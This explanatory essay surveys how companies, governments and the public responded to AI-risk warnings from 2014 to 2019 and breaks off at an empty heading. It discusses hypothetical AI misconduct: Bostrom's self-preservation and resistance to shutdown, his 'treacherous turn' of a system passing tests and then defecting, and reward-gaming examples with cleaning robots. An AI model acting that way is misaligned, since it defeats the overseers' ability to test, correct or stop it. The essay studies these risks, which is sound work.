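# How companies, governments and the public reacted to warnings about AI danger, 2014 to 2019

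## The warnings and what they asked for

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), a field of computer science, try to make machines do things that take intelligence in people, such as recognising a face or choosing a good move in a game. Between 2014 and 2019, several well-known scientists, philosophers and technology executives warned that AI could do great harm, and some thought people could lose control of it altogether. How well companies, governments and the public reacted depends a good deal on what the warnings were, because the people who gave them feared different dangers and asked for different things, some of them surprisingly modest.

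### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Every AI product of the 2010s was *narrow AI*, a system for one task or a small set of tasks. Some of these systems already beat people at their task. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) gave the examples of playing chess, ranking search results and transcribing speech, and noted that these programs had no general intelligence. An *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) would be at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks. AGI was hypothetical, and writers of the period treated it that way. They often called it "general AI" or "full AI". A *superintelligence* would be far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

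*Loss of control* is the danger that a highly capable system will pursue aims its makers did not intend, and that nobody will be able to stop or correct it. At worst this is an *existential risk*, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's prospects.

People worried about AI before the technology existed. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists Good and several earlier writers. A few small institutes took up the problem after 2000, but they had close ties to transhumanism, a movement for enhancing human beings through technology, and were some way outside the scientific mainstream.

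In deep learning, programmers build a large network of simple computing units, arranged in many layers, instead of writing rules for the task. A training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network as the network works through examples. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto used deep learning to win the main image recognition contest, with an error rate of about 15% against about 26% for the runner-up. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, trained a program to play Atari video games using only the picture on the screen and the score.

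In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go has far too many positions for a computer to search through, and many experts had thought such a win was about ten years away. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. It could only play Go, so the match was evidence about the speed of progress but much weaker evidence about general intelligence. The match came after the warnings of 2014 and 2015, but it made them much harder to dismiss.

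### Bostrom's argument

The fullest case for worrying about loss of control was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which came out in July 2014. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group on threats to humanity's survival. The core of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine might go from about human ability to far beyond it quickly, and the first project to get there could gain power over all its rivals.
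2. High intelligence does not guarantee aims that people would approve of.
3. Almost any aim gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and to gather resources.
4. People depend on those same resources, and they might try to switch the system off.
5. So unless the makers get the system's aims right beforehand, the likely outcome is catastrophe.

*Taking superintelligence seriously*, Miles Brundage's 2015 review of Bostrom's book, discusses Bostrom's formula for step 1. In the formula, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"), or dI/dt = O/R. While human programmers supply the effort, O need not depend on how intelligent the system is. Past a "crossover point", the system does most of the work of improving itself, and O rises with I. If O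 rises in proportion to I while R stays constant, growth is exponential. If R rises as fast as O, growth is only linear and there is no explosion. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends heavily on R, and nobody had good data on it.

Step 2 is the *orthogonality thesis*. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a machine could be highly intelligent and still aim only to count the grains of sand on an island. The thesis is a claim about what is possible and by itself predicts nothing. Bostrom added a more worrying point, that a simple aim like this would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values.

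Step 3 is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate goals help with nearly every final one. A system can't finish its task once it is switched off, so it has reason to prevent a shutdown even if nobody gave it any interest in survival. It has the same reason to resist changes to its goals. Bostrom's stock example was a superintelligence whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible. It might kill people because they could turn it off, then use the atoms in their bodies to make more paperclips.

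In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, Bostrom argued that a system might cooperate while it is weak and change course once it is too strong for anyone to stop. He called this the *treacherous turn*. The system need not be deceptive from the start. He imagined one meant to make its sponsor happy, which for a long time gives helpful answers and earns money. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve this better. If a dangerous system would also pass its makers' tests before release, no number of passed tests can show that a system is safe.

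The critics whom Brundage quoted disputed step 1. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks using many separate modules, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to race ahead of the whole world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology reliably speeds its progress. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought that exponentially growing complexity might block machines' progress, and that human intelligence perhaps faces the same limit. These are good objections, because if growth is slow, people have time to notice and fix problems, and no single system has to end up in charge. But they don't refute steps 2 and 3, and Brundage seems about right that Bostrom had shown the danger deserved serious research but had not settled whether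 fast growth would happen.

The book had less detail on what anyone should do about the danger, as Brundage complained. Bostrom wanted researchers to work out how to give a superintelligent system good aims before anyone could build one. He also wanted AI projects to collaborate and superintelligence to be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He did not ask anyone to stop. In the 2014 interview he called the question of stopping "somewhat idle", because the incentives to continue were strong and too many people in too many fields were contributing.

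### Hawking and Musk

Two months before the book appeared, the physicist Stephen Hawking had made a similar case in *Stephen Hawking* (2014), an article in The Independent that he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They ordered the dangers by date, from weapons that choose their own targets, to economic upheaval, to machines that repeatedly improve their own design. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that hardly anyone outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on these problems. Their only request was a general one, that "all of us" should ask what we can do now.

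Hawking made his better-known remark in December 2014, when asked about the new system he used to speak. He said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In the BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (2014), he did not ask anyone to act. The report also quotes Rollo Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time".

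Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, brought up regulation while answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014. He guessed that AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), said he was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps both national and international. The request was tentative, and he gave no detail about what a regulator would do. The press mostly focused on another phrase from the event, as in the headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*. Musk repeated the request more forcefully to US state governors in 2017.

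### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run non-profit that Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, held a conference in Puerto Rico in early January 2015. An open letter followed on 11 January. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), reports that more than 70 researchers were on the first list of signatories. The letter had over 4,000 signatories a week later and eventually more than 11,000.

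The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild compared with Hawking's and Musk's remarks. The signatories call the potential benefits "huge" and recommend only "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". They do not mention regulation or slowing down. The words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear, and "law" appears once, in a list of academic disciplines whose help the research would need.

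The dangers are in the research agenda that went with the letter, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, also published as an article. Its short-term half runs from unemployment and inequality through liability for self-driving cars to privacy and autonomous weapons. It then sets out four technical problems:

- Verification: did I build the system right?
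- Validity: did I build the right system?
- Security: can outsiders manipulate it?
- Control: if I built it wrong, can I still fix it?

The example for validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again, which meets the formal requirement but leaves the floor dirty. The long-term half covers the same four problems for much more capable systems, including how to design one that will not resist being turned off. Work on making AI systems do what their designers intend is now called *AI safety research*.

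In the agenda, Russell and colleagues treat government policy as a subject for study, including whether states could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons and how to judge policies. They mention a legal scholar's proposal for a US Federal Robotics Commission but do not ask Congress to create it. They compare long-term research to home insurance. People buy a modest amount of insurance without thinking a fire is likely, and a modest investment in research is likewise justified if the chance of building human-level AI is more than negligible.

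The letter's mildness probably explains who signed it. All three founders of DeepMind signed, as did the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, Google's director of research, a Microsoft research director and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, alongside Bostrom, Hawking and Musk. That group probably would not have agreed to call for a regulator. Some of the companies' reactions to the letter therefore came from people who had signed it. Musk announced a $10 million donation for the research four days after the letter was published, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015).

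### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California, where it sought agreement on something broader. The result was a set of *AI principles*, a published list of values or rules to guide work on AI. The organisers collected proposals from existing reports, surveyed the participants, had small groups rewrite the drafts and then polled everyone on each version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), at least 90% of participants supported each of the final 23 principles.

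The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) go well beyond research, calling for teams developing AI to cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" and for states to avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The last five principles concern the longer term. Under number 21, catastrophic and existential risks require planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", and number 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems that improve or copy themselves. Most of the principles don't specify who should carry them out. They are *soft law*, meaning guidelines or declarations that no court enforces, unlike *binding law* such as statutes and treaties.

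The 90% figure also includes some people who had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who signed, accepted the principle against assuming any upper limit on future AI. But he disliked that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was close, which he called "a distraction" from nearer and probably bigger problems. He worried more about job loss and about a terrorist with an AI system.

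### Three strands of concern

Weld's complaint points to a division that lasted throughout the period. Loss of control was one of three worries, and the other two had their own advocates.

*Autonomous weapons* select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wanted governments to ban them by treaty, and thousands of AI researchers backed a ban in a separate letter in July 2015. The case for a ban did not depend on superintelligence. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor who signed the Asilomar principles, said he was worried about "stupid AI", weapons unable to tell a soldier from a civilian.

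*Present harms* are the biased decisions, surveillance, accidents and lost jobs caused by systems already in use. Most warnings about them came from journalists, civil-rights advocates and a different set of computer scientists. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to score defendants on their risk of reoffending. They found that among people who did not reoffend, the program had marked black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, issued principles on algorithms in January 2017, the same month as the Asilomar principles (Roger Clarke's index of such documents lists both). The association wanted explanations of automated decisions, records that outsiders could audit, and a way for people to contest a result.

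| Strand | Who raised it | What they asked for | Of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Bostrom, Hawking, Musk, some signatories of the 2015 letter | Research; Musk also wanted regulatory oversight | AI researchers and their funders; for Musk, governments too |
| Autonomous weapons | Human Rights Watch, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, AI researchers | A treaty banning them | Governments |
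| Present harms | Journalists, civil-rights advocates, computer scientists | Explanations, audits, ways to contest decisions | Companies and public bodies using the systems, and regulators |

The people with the gravest fears generally asked for the least, and they had some reason to. Bostrom said that nobody yet knew how to give a superintelligence safe aims, so a law requiring it would have achieved little. Governments could, however, start immediately on banning a class of weapons or auditing a scoring program.

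### Three yardsticks

Whether a response matched the concern depends on what one measures it against, and there are at least three reasonable choices.

The most lenient way to judge reactions to warnings about loss of control is by what the warners asked for. A company that paid for some safety research in 2016 did what the signatories of the open letter wanted. Hardly anyone but Musk was disappointed when a government passed no law on superintelligence. The same standard is strict for autonomous weapons, because the campaigners wanted a treaty, and states either agree on one or they do not.

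One can also judge a reaction by what the people responding believed at the time. An official who sincerely thought AGI was a century away had little reason to spend money on it. An executive who thought it might kill everyone, but kept only a handful of people on safety while hundreds worked on making systems more powerful, fell short by their own standards, even if the company had met every outside request. These beliefs are hard to establish because executives and ministers have reasons to sound calm in public, and sometimes reasons to sound alarmed. Private letters and internal memos are therefore better evidence than speeches.

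Several of the warners have since changed their positions considerably. The Future of Life Institute, which recommended research in 2015, called in 2023 for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Bengio, who had used his "wall" argument against Bostrom, signed a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On weapons, ministers and UN officials were still calling on states in September 2026 to begin negotiating a treaty.

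The same act can meet one of these standards and fail another. A company that gave a few million dollars to safety research in 2015 would have done what the letter asked, but the sum was strangely small if its leaders privately put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. Whether it was enough depends on how the research turned out and how fast the technology moved, which nobody could have known at the time. On the insurance argument of Russell and colleagues, a house that has not burned down does not prove that the policy was a waste of money, and the absence of a catastrophe so far does not show that the people who did little in 2015 had judged the risk correctly.

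## Public statements by company leaders and officials

Elon Musk repeated his call for regulation on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island. He told them that governments should act on AI before anything went wrong, because "by the time we are reactive in AI regulation, it's too late". Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, was surprised that anyone would propose regulations before knowing what they were dealing with. Musk answered that he wanted an agency that would first find out what the companies were doing and only then write rules.

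Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, replied eight days later in a live video. He said he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and that doing so was "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would soon help to diagnose diseases and prevent car crashes, so anyone who wanted to slow it down was arguing against those benefits. Musk wrote on Twitter that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was "limited".

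Musk and Zuckerberg were mostly talking about different things. Zuckerberg's examples were all narrow AI, while Musk feared far more capable systems. A country could have both safer cars and an agency that monitors AGI research. Zuckerberg's objection holds only if the agency would delay ordinary products, and they never discussed whether it would.

Most public replies to the warnings made one of four claims. Some people said that AGI was impossible or too distant to matter, others said that present harms mattered more, and others said that alarm would damage research. A few accepted the danger but thought rivals would build the technology anyway.

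### Too far off to worry about

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a problem one day, but nobody had landed there yet. He saw no realistic way for the software he and his colleagues were writing to become malevolent. Stuart Russell objected in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. DeepMind's founders had made general AI their goal, and work toward it was already under way.

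At a conference in Stockholm in June 2016, Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, asked whether people wouldn't notice computers getting out of hand and start switching them off. He called the idea of a program that kept escaping to another computer "a movie". Nick Bostrom had already answered this objection with a scenario he called the "treacherous turn", in which people notice nothing wrong until it is too late.

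Senior figures at Microsoft disagreed about the danger. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, wrote that he agreed with Elon Musk and did not understand why some people were not concerned. He expected superintelligence to become a worry a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs. The same week, Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's main research laboratory, said he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI.

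Barack Obama was the most senior official to discuss the subject at any length, in an interview published in *Wired* in October 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies how to keep very capable systems under control, excerpted the interview in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Obama thought general AI was "still a reasonably long way away", and he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. But he also saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" that would show general intelligence was approaching. If it took three or five decades to arrive, he thought, later generations would see it coming and "figure it out".

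Obama's version of the argument that AGI is too far off to worry about now is better than Ng's because he named something that would change his mind. The argument still depends on how long AGI will take to arrive and how long people will need to prepare for it. Like nearly everyone else who made this argument, Obama gave a rough figure for the first but none for the second.

### Present harms first

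*Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) contains replies to Musk's speech from five people who worked on AI or wrote about it. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called Musk's "obsession" a distraction from the effects of AI on jobs and weapons. He said AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". He preferred research on "AI guardians", systems that would check whether other AI systems obey the law.

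Toby Walsh also found Musk alarmist but came to the opposite conclusion about regulation. Most of the 300 leading researchers he had recently surveyed thought that machines as smart as people were at least 50 years away, and he expected safety researchers to have worked out the necessary safeguards by then. But he wanted governments to start regulating existing systems immediately, citing biased algorithms, killer robots, tech companies' control of medical data and the distortion of political debate. He doubted that the companies could be left to regulate themselves.

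People who think present harms matter more can therefore still disagree about whether to regulate AI. Etzioni's own position shifted within weeks, and in September 2017 he proposed three rules for AI in the New York Times, including one requiring AI systems to disclose that they are not human.

The charge of distraction is harder to assess. It holds only if attention to superintelligence reduces attention to bias or unemployment, and none of the five offered evidence for that. In this one case, Musk's speech seems to have drawn attention to such issues, since it gave the five the occasion to discuss jobs, privacy and weapons in a popular science magazine.

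### Alarm as a threat to research

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a Washington think tank that takes money from large technology companies. Each year it gave a mocking Luddite Award, named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In January 2016, after an online vote, it gave the award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse, and singled out Musk and Hawking. Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, conceded that neither man was really a Luddite, but he complained that they had demonised AI in the popular imagination and that fear would slow down a technology the economy needed.

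The award was a stunt, but researchers had some reason to be nervous, because funding for AI had collapsed before, in periods they call "AI winters". Those collapses came after researchers had promised more than they delivered, however, and had little to do with public fear that machines would become too clever. The alarm of 2014 and 2015 also did no visible damage to public funding. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* puts the US government's spending on unclassified AI research at $1.1 billion in 2015, with $1.2 billion expected for 2016.

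### Rivals will build it anyway

On 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also mentioned threats that are difficult to predict and said he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, but most headlines left this out. Elon Musk responded three days later that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war.

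Martin Ford, who wrote a book on robots and unemployment, was one of the five people Scharping asked about Musk's speech. He called the existential worry legitimate but said the danger was at least 30 to 50 years away. He opposed immediate regulation, perhaps most importantly because the United States was competing with China and could not risk falling behind.

Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In December 2015, he and Musk helped found OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that set out to build advanced AI. They argued that it was safer for many people to have AI than for one company to control it.

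This is the only one of the four claims that involves admitting the danger. It is awkward to answer because every developer really would be overtaken if it stopped alone. That is a reason for rivals to seek agreements with each other, but Ford and many others concluded instead that their own side should go faster.

### The consultation of 2016

Speeches are hard to compare because each speaker chooses what to address. In the summer of 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (2016) nearly solved this problem, unintentionally, by inviting anyone to comment on the same 11 topics. The third was "the safety and control issues for AI". The office set a deadline of 22 July and a limit of 2,000 words. Nobody had to reply or cover every topic, so a company that did not mention superintelligence may have used its space for something else.

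The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) contains 161 responses from slightly fewer respondents, because several wrote more than once and the response from X, Alphabet's experimental laboratory, appears twice. One person wrote only to welcome artificial overlords. A truck driver warned that automation would take one of the country's most common jobs. The organisations gave more detailed answers.

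| Respondent | On AGI or superintelligence | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Possible within decades, with serious risks | Public money for AI safety research, no regulation yet |
| MIRI | Systems may pursue the wrong goals too well | Safety research, cooperation between developers, no broad regulation |
| Boeing | "Dubious benefits and ominous consequences" | Study of the ethics, independent fail-safes, treaties on autonomous weapons |
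| X | Not mentioned | Research by sector, no early prescriptive rules |
| AAAI, the largest AI society | Most researchers sceptical | Safety engineering, perhaps limits on automated decisions |
| ACM SIGAI, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery | Decades away, perhaps never | Demystifying AI for the public |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Fears rest on a misunderstanding | No broad regulation, better public data |
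| Niskanen Center, a think tank | Speculative | No talk of doomsday, regulatory restraint |

The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents about three million businesses, came closest to calling the danger impossible. Tim Day wrote on its behalf that fears of rogue AI depend on the idea that machines can become sentient, whereas AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". Another response similarly argued that a robot vacuum cleaner, even one that learns from its owner's complaints, will never fly or climb the walls because its program and motors do not allow it.

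Vacuum cleaners do stay within their parameters. So does a program that can write software or send messages, but its parameters allow an enormous range of actions, some of them harmful. The Chamber also rebutted an argument that the people who worried most were not making, that machines would become conscious. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in his own response that the concern had little to do with Hollywood's "emergent consciousness" and was instead that systems might pursue their programmed goals "all too well" when those goals were not quite what people intended.

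X endorsed the research topics in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities had published that June. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which might switch off its camera if rewarded for seeing no mess, or knock over a vase if rewarded for speed. X treated these as practical problems to solve in making better products, and asked governments not to impose prescriptive rules early on.

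Boeing's answer was the oddest of the set and in some ways expressed the most concern. Manuel Beltran wrote that the benefits of narrow AI were self-evident but that an AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". He had in mind a 2010 incident in which a military drone, the MQ-8B Fire Scout, strayed over Washington after its control measures failed. Boeing was looking into a separate, tamper-proof device that would watch a drone's behaviour and override the controls if it did anything unexpected, and Beltran suggested the same model for other AI systems. He also doubted that anyone could fully test a system that learns, because tests can establish roughly what it is likely to do but never that it "cannot do something wrong". He therefore thought AI should get a licence, like a human driver, instead of a certificate.

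Two professional societies were dismissive about superintelligence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of it "as put forth in Nick Bostrom's recent book". Sven Koenig of ACM SIGAI complained, in an excerpt that MIRI reprinted, that the media featured "celebrity non-experts". He thought waves of exaggerated optimism were as harmful as waves of pessimism, because people who believe too much in AI will use it carelessly and then turn against it.

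AAAI went further on policy than Bostrom. It called research on safer methods "urgently needed" and suggested that government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could still oversee them. It gave high-speed financial trading as an example of a dangerous race. Bostrom, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, said that regulating AI because of long-term concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable", because current systems were nowhere near powerful enough. He asked for funding for four research topics, including interruptibility (how to keep a system from resisting people who want to stop it) and value learning (having a system infer what people want from imperfect evidence).

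Respondents' fear of superintelligence was a very poor predictor of how much regulation they wanted. MIRI and the Niskanen Center both advised against broad rules, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan, who compared future AI to atomic bombs, was one of the few who wanted strict rules. He proposed licences, government oversight and compulsory decision logs for the riskiest systems, and predicted that industry would fight this "tooth and nail".

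In the one request from people worried about AI that included a number, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute recommended that at least 5% of AI funding go to safety and related work. That would have been about $60 million a year, based on the government's estimate of its research spending for 2016.

### "Little impact on current policy"

The US government responded on 12 October 2016, when the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The council's officials had held five public workshops, including one on safety and control, and they clearly understood the warnings. The report describes how an "intelligence explosion" of the kind Bostrom feared might leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", and it quotes the cleaning-robot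 problems at length.

They also judged all this to be remote, writing that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed human intelligence across the board within 20 years. They cited and agreed with the consensus of "the private-sector expert community" that general AI was at least decades away. The government had thus taken its estimate of the danger's timing partly from the industry that would bear the cost of any rules. The same document mentioned a survey in which half of the researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040. That is hard to reconcile with "very unlikely" by 2036, although the officials did call such predictions highly uncertain.

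On regulation, the officials reported a general consensus among those who wrote in that broad rules for AI would be inadvisable, and they preferred to adapt existing ones, such as those for cars and aircraft. On superintelligence they concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The reasoning behind that conclusion deserves more attention than it usually gets:

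1. If the fears are justified, government should deal with present risks to security, privacy and safety, because that builds the capacity to deal with bigger ones, and it should fund research on longer-term capabilities.
2. If the fears are not justified, government should do almost exactly the same things.
3. So government does not need to decide whether the fears are justified before it acts.

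The officials' reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because the odds do not matter when one policy is best whatever turns out to be true. The officials also did fairly well by the standards of the people warning about AI at the time. The policy fit what the worried respondents had asked for, which was mainly research, and MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on AGI "reasonable".

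The weak point is the word "almost". Suppose officials see a 1% chance that the fears are justified, and an extra precaution costs $100 million. The money is wasted if the fears are groundless, but the precaution is still worth buying if it would prevent more than $10 billion of harm when they are justified. Human extinction would do more harm than that. When the stakes are so unequal, a small difference between the best policies for the two cases can matter a great deal.

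The council's officials differed, however, in recommending a steady increase in AI research of all kinds. Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, had said that his biggest worry about AI was not having enough of it. More research makes good sense if the fears are baseless, but if they are justified, faster progress leaves less time to prepare unless safety research grows at least as quickly. The 5% that Mallah had asked for was meant to keep safety research growing at that pace, but the council's report contains no such target.

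If it takes 25 years to work out safeguards and get countries to agree on them, a government in 2016 could safely wait if AGI was 60 years away, but was already late and needed to hurry if it was 20 years away. The 25-year figure is not absurd, since campaigners had already spent years seeking a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2016, and states have still not begun to negotiate one in late 2026.

The officials had an answer to this, and it was the same as Obama's. Government would watch for signs that general AI was approaching. They recommended that a subcommittee track milestones and report to senior officials, that government follow progress abroad, and that industry say when a milestone was close. Researchers at the workshops had suggested what to look for:

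- One system handles a wide range of loosely defined tasks, like a robot that does all the housework as well as a person.
- A single method replaces several that used to be separate.
- A system transfers what it has learned, so that training in English-to-Spanish translation helps it translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian.

The list of signs was sensible. By about 2023, chatbots built on a single method could translate between dozens of languages and write passable Russian poetry, but no robot could yet do housework reliably. The second and third signs had appeared within seven years, much less than the three to five decades Obama had mentioned. The officials also correctly predicted that monitoring would become harder if competition made the laboratories more secretive. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details.

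The argument works if AGI is far off, if fixing today's problems prepares people for tomorrow's, and if the warning comes early enough to act on. The second condition was reasonable, and the cleaning-robot paper is good evidence for it. The first and third were forecasts. With ten of the 20 years gone, "very unlikely" looks much less safe than it did in 2016. The recommendations were not binding, and the administration that made them left office three months later. The one promised sequel, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), came out that December and was about jobs.

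### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who had also answered the consultation, criticized the report on different grounds. The council's officials had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the impact of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) argued that it should be compared to the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He expected that machines would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. He also expected the rich to buy bigger artificial minds and use them to get richer, until ordinary people could no longer follow the most important policy debates.

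Hibbard argued that the officials had underestimated AI's impact and so made weak recommendations on openness. They wanted transparency from state and local systems funded by federal grants. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems. To enforce that right, he wanted government to look for hidden systems as it looks for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In his response to the consultation, he had suggested finding the hidden systems by their use of energy, computer chips and network capacity.

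Hibbard suspected that the officials knew better and did not want to alarm the public, but this was a guess, since his only evidence was that they were very smart. The proposal he put to the government in 2016, a search for every powerful AI system, is more damaging to the council's argument, because whether to adopt it depended heavily on whether the fears were justified. The search would be expensive and intrusive. It would be hard to justify if AI is about as important as the mobile phone, but it might well be worthwhile if Hibbard was right about AI's impact.

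### What companies told investors

Companies whose shares trade in the United States must list the main risks to their business in an annual report. Leaving out an important risk can lead to lawsuits, so these lists are much gloomier than the companies' speeches.

In August 2018, Microsoft added a warning to investors that AI algorithms may be flawed and that data may be insufficient or biased. It added that its reputation might suffer if it sold AI products that were controversial because of their effects on human rights, privacy or employment. Alphabet followed in February 2019 with a shorter warning that products using AI could raise new ethical, technological and legal challenges, or worsen existing ones, and that this could hurt its brands and revenues.

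Both companies therefore acknowledged present harms in a document where a false statement could be costly. Two years earlier, the Chamber of Commerce had assured the White House that existing laws covered AI well. Neither company mentioned loss of control, but that omission is weak evidence of their views, because the lists cover risks to the business that investors might sue over, and a remote danger to all of humanity is not that kind of risk. The warnings do not prove deep worry either, since lawyers add such passages partly for protection and listing a risk does the company little harm.

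### Speech and belief

Public statements are good evidence of what people knew. By October 2016, for example, US government officials had summarised the argument about superintelligence competently and decided that it should not drive policy. Statements also show what people were willing to ask for in public.

These public statements are poor evidence of what anyone believed. Zuckerberg had products to sell and Atkinson had corporate funders, but people can also benefit from raising alarm. Musk co-chaired OpenAI when he spoke to the governors, and a regulator that slowed Google down would have suited OpenAI. It would also have been a nuisance to Tesla, whose cars relied on AI, so his interests conflicted. He had said much the same in 2014, before OpenAI existed, which is some evidence that he meant it. Statements that go against a speaker's interest are better evidence of belief, so Boeing's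 doubts about AGI are more telling than the Chamber's confidence.

Omissions are the hardest part of these statements to interpret. In its response to the consultation, DeepMind supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, a bold position for a company owned by Google. The rest of the response is reassuring. DeepMind described AI as "a tool that we humans will design, control and direct" and did not mention loss of control. In the response printed just before it, Bostrom named two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among the experts who shared his long-term concerns. Both had signed the open letter of 2015. An official who read only DeepMind's submission would not have guessed that its founders were worried. Emails that came out years later are a much better guide to what they told one another in private.

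## Studies of the ethics documents

Between 2016 and 2019, companies, governments, professional societies and campaign groups published well over a hundred sets of AI principles. In one respect these documents are better evidence than speeches, because an organisation had to approve them. Researchers could also collect them and compare what each sector wrote about.

Jessica Fjeld, who led one of these comparisons at Harvard, recalled that in early 2018 a new set of principles seemed to appear "every other day" (Berkman Klein Center, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, 2020). *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) covers 200 documents, mostly from two public inventories. Of these, 129 came out between 2017 and 2019, including 61 in 2018. Another 27 had no date, so the true figures are probably a little higher.

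Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a run of scandals caused the wave of ethics documents. In 2016 ProPublica published its study of the risk scores used by courts. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and the press reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook users' data for political advertising without their consent. This explanation is only a guess, but the scandals fit the documents' dates better than the warnings of 2014 and 2015 do. They also fit the documents' content, which was nearly all about present harms.

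### Agreement on the words

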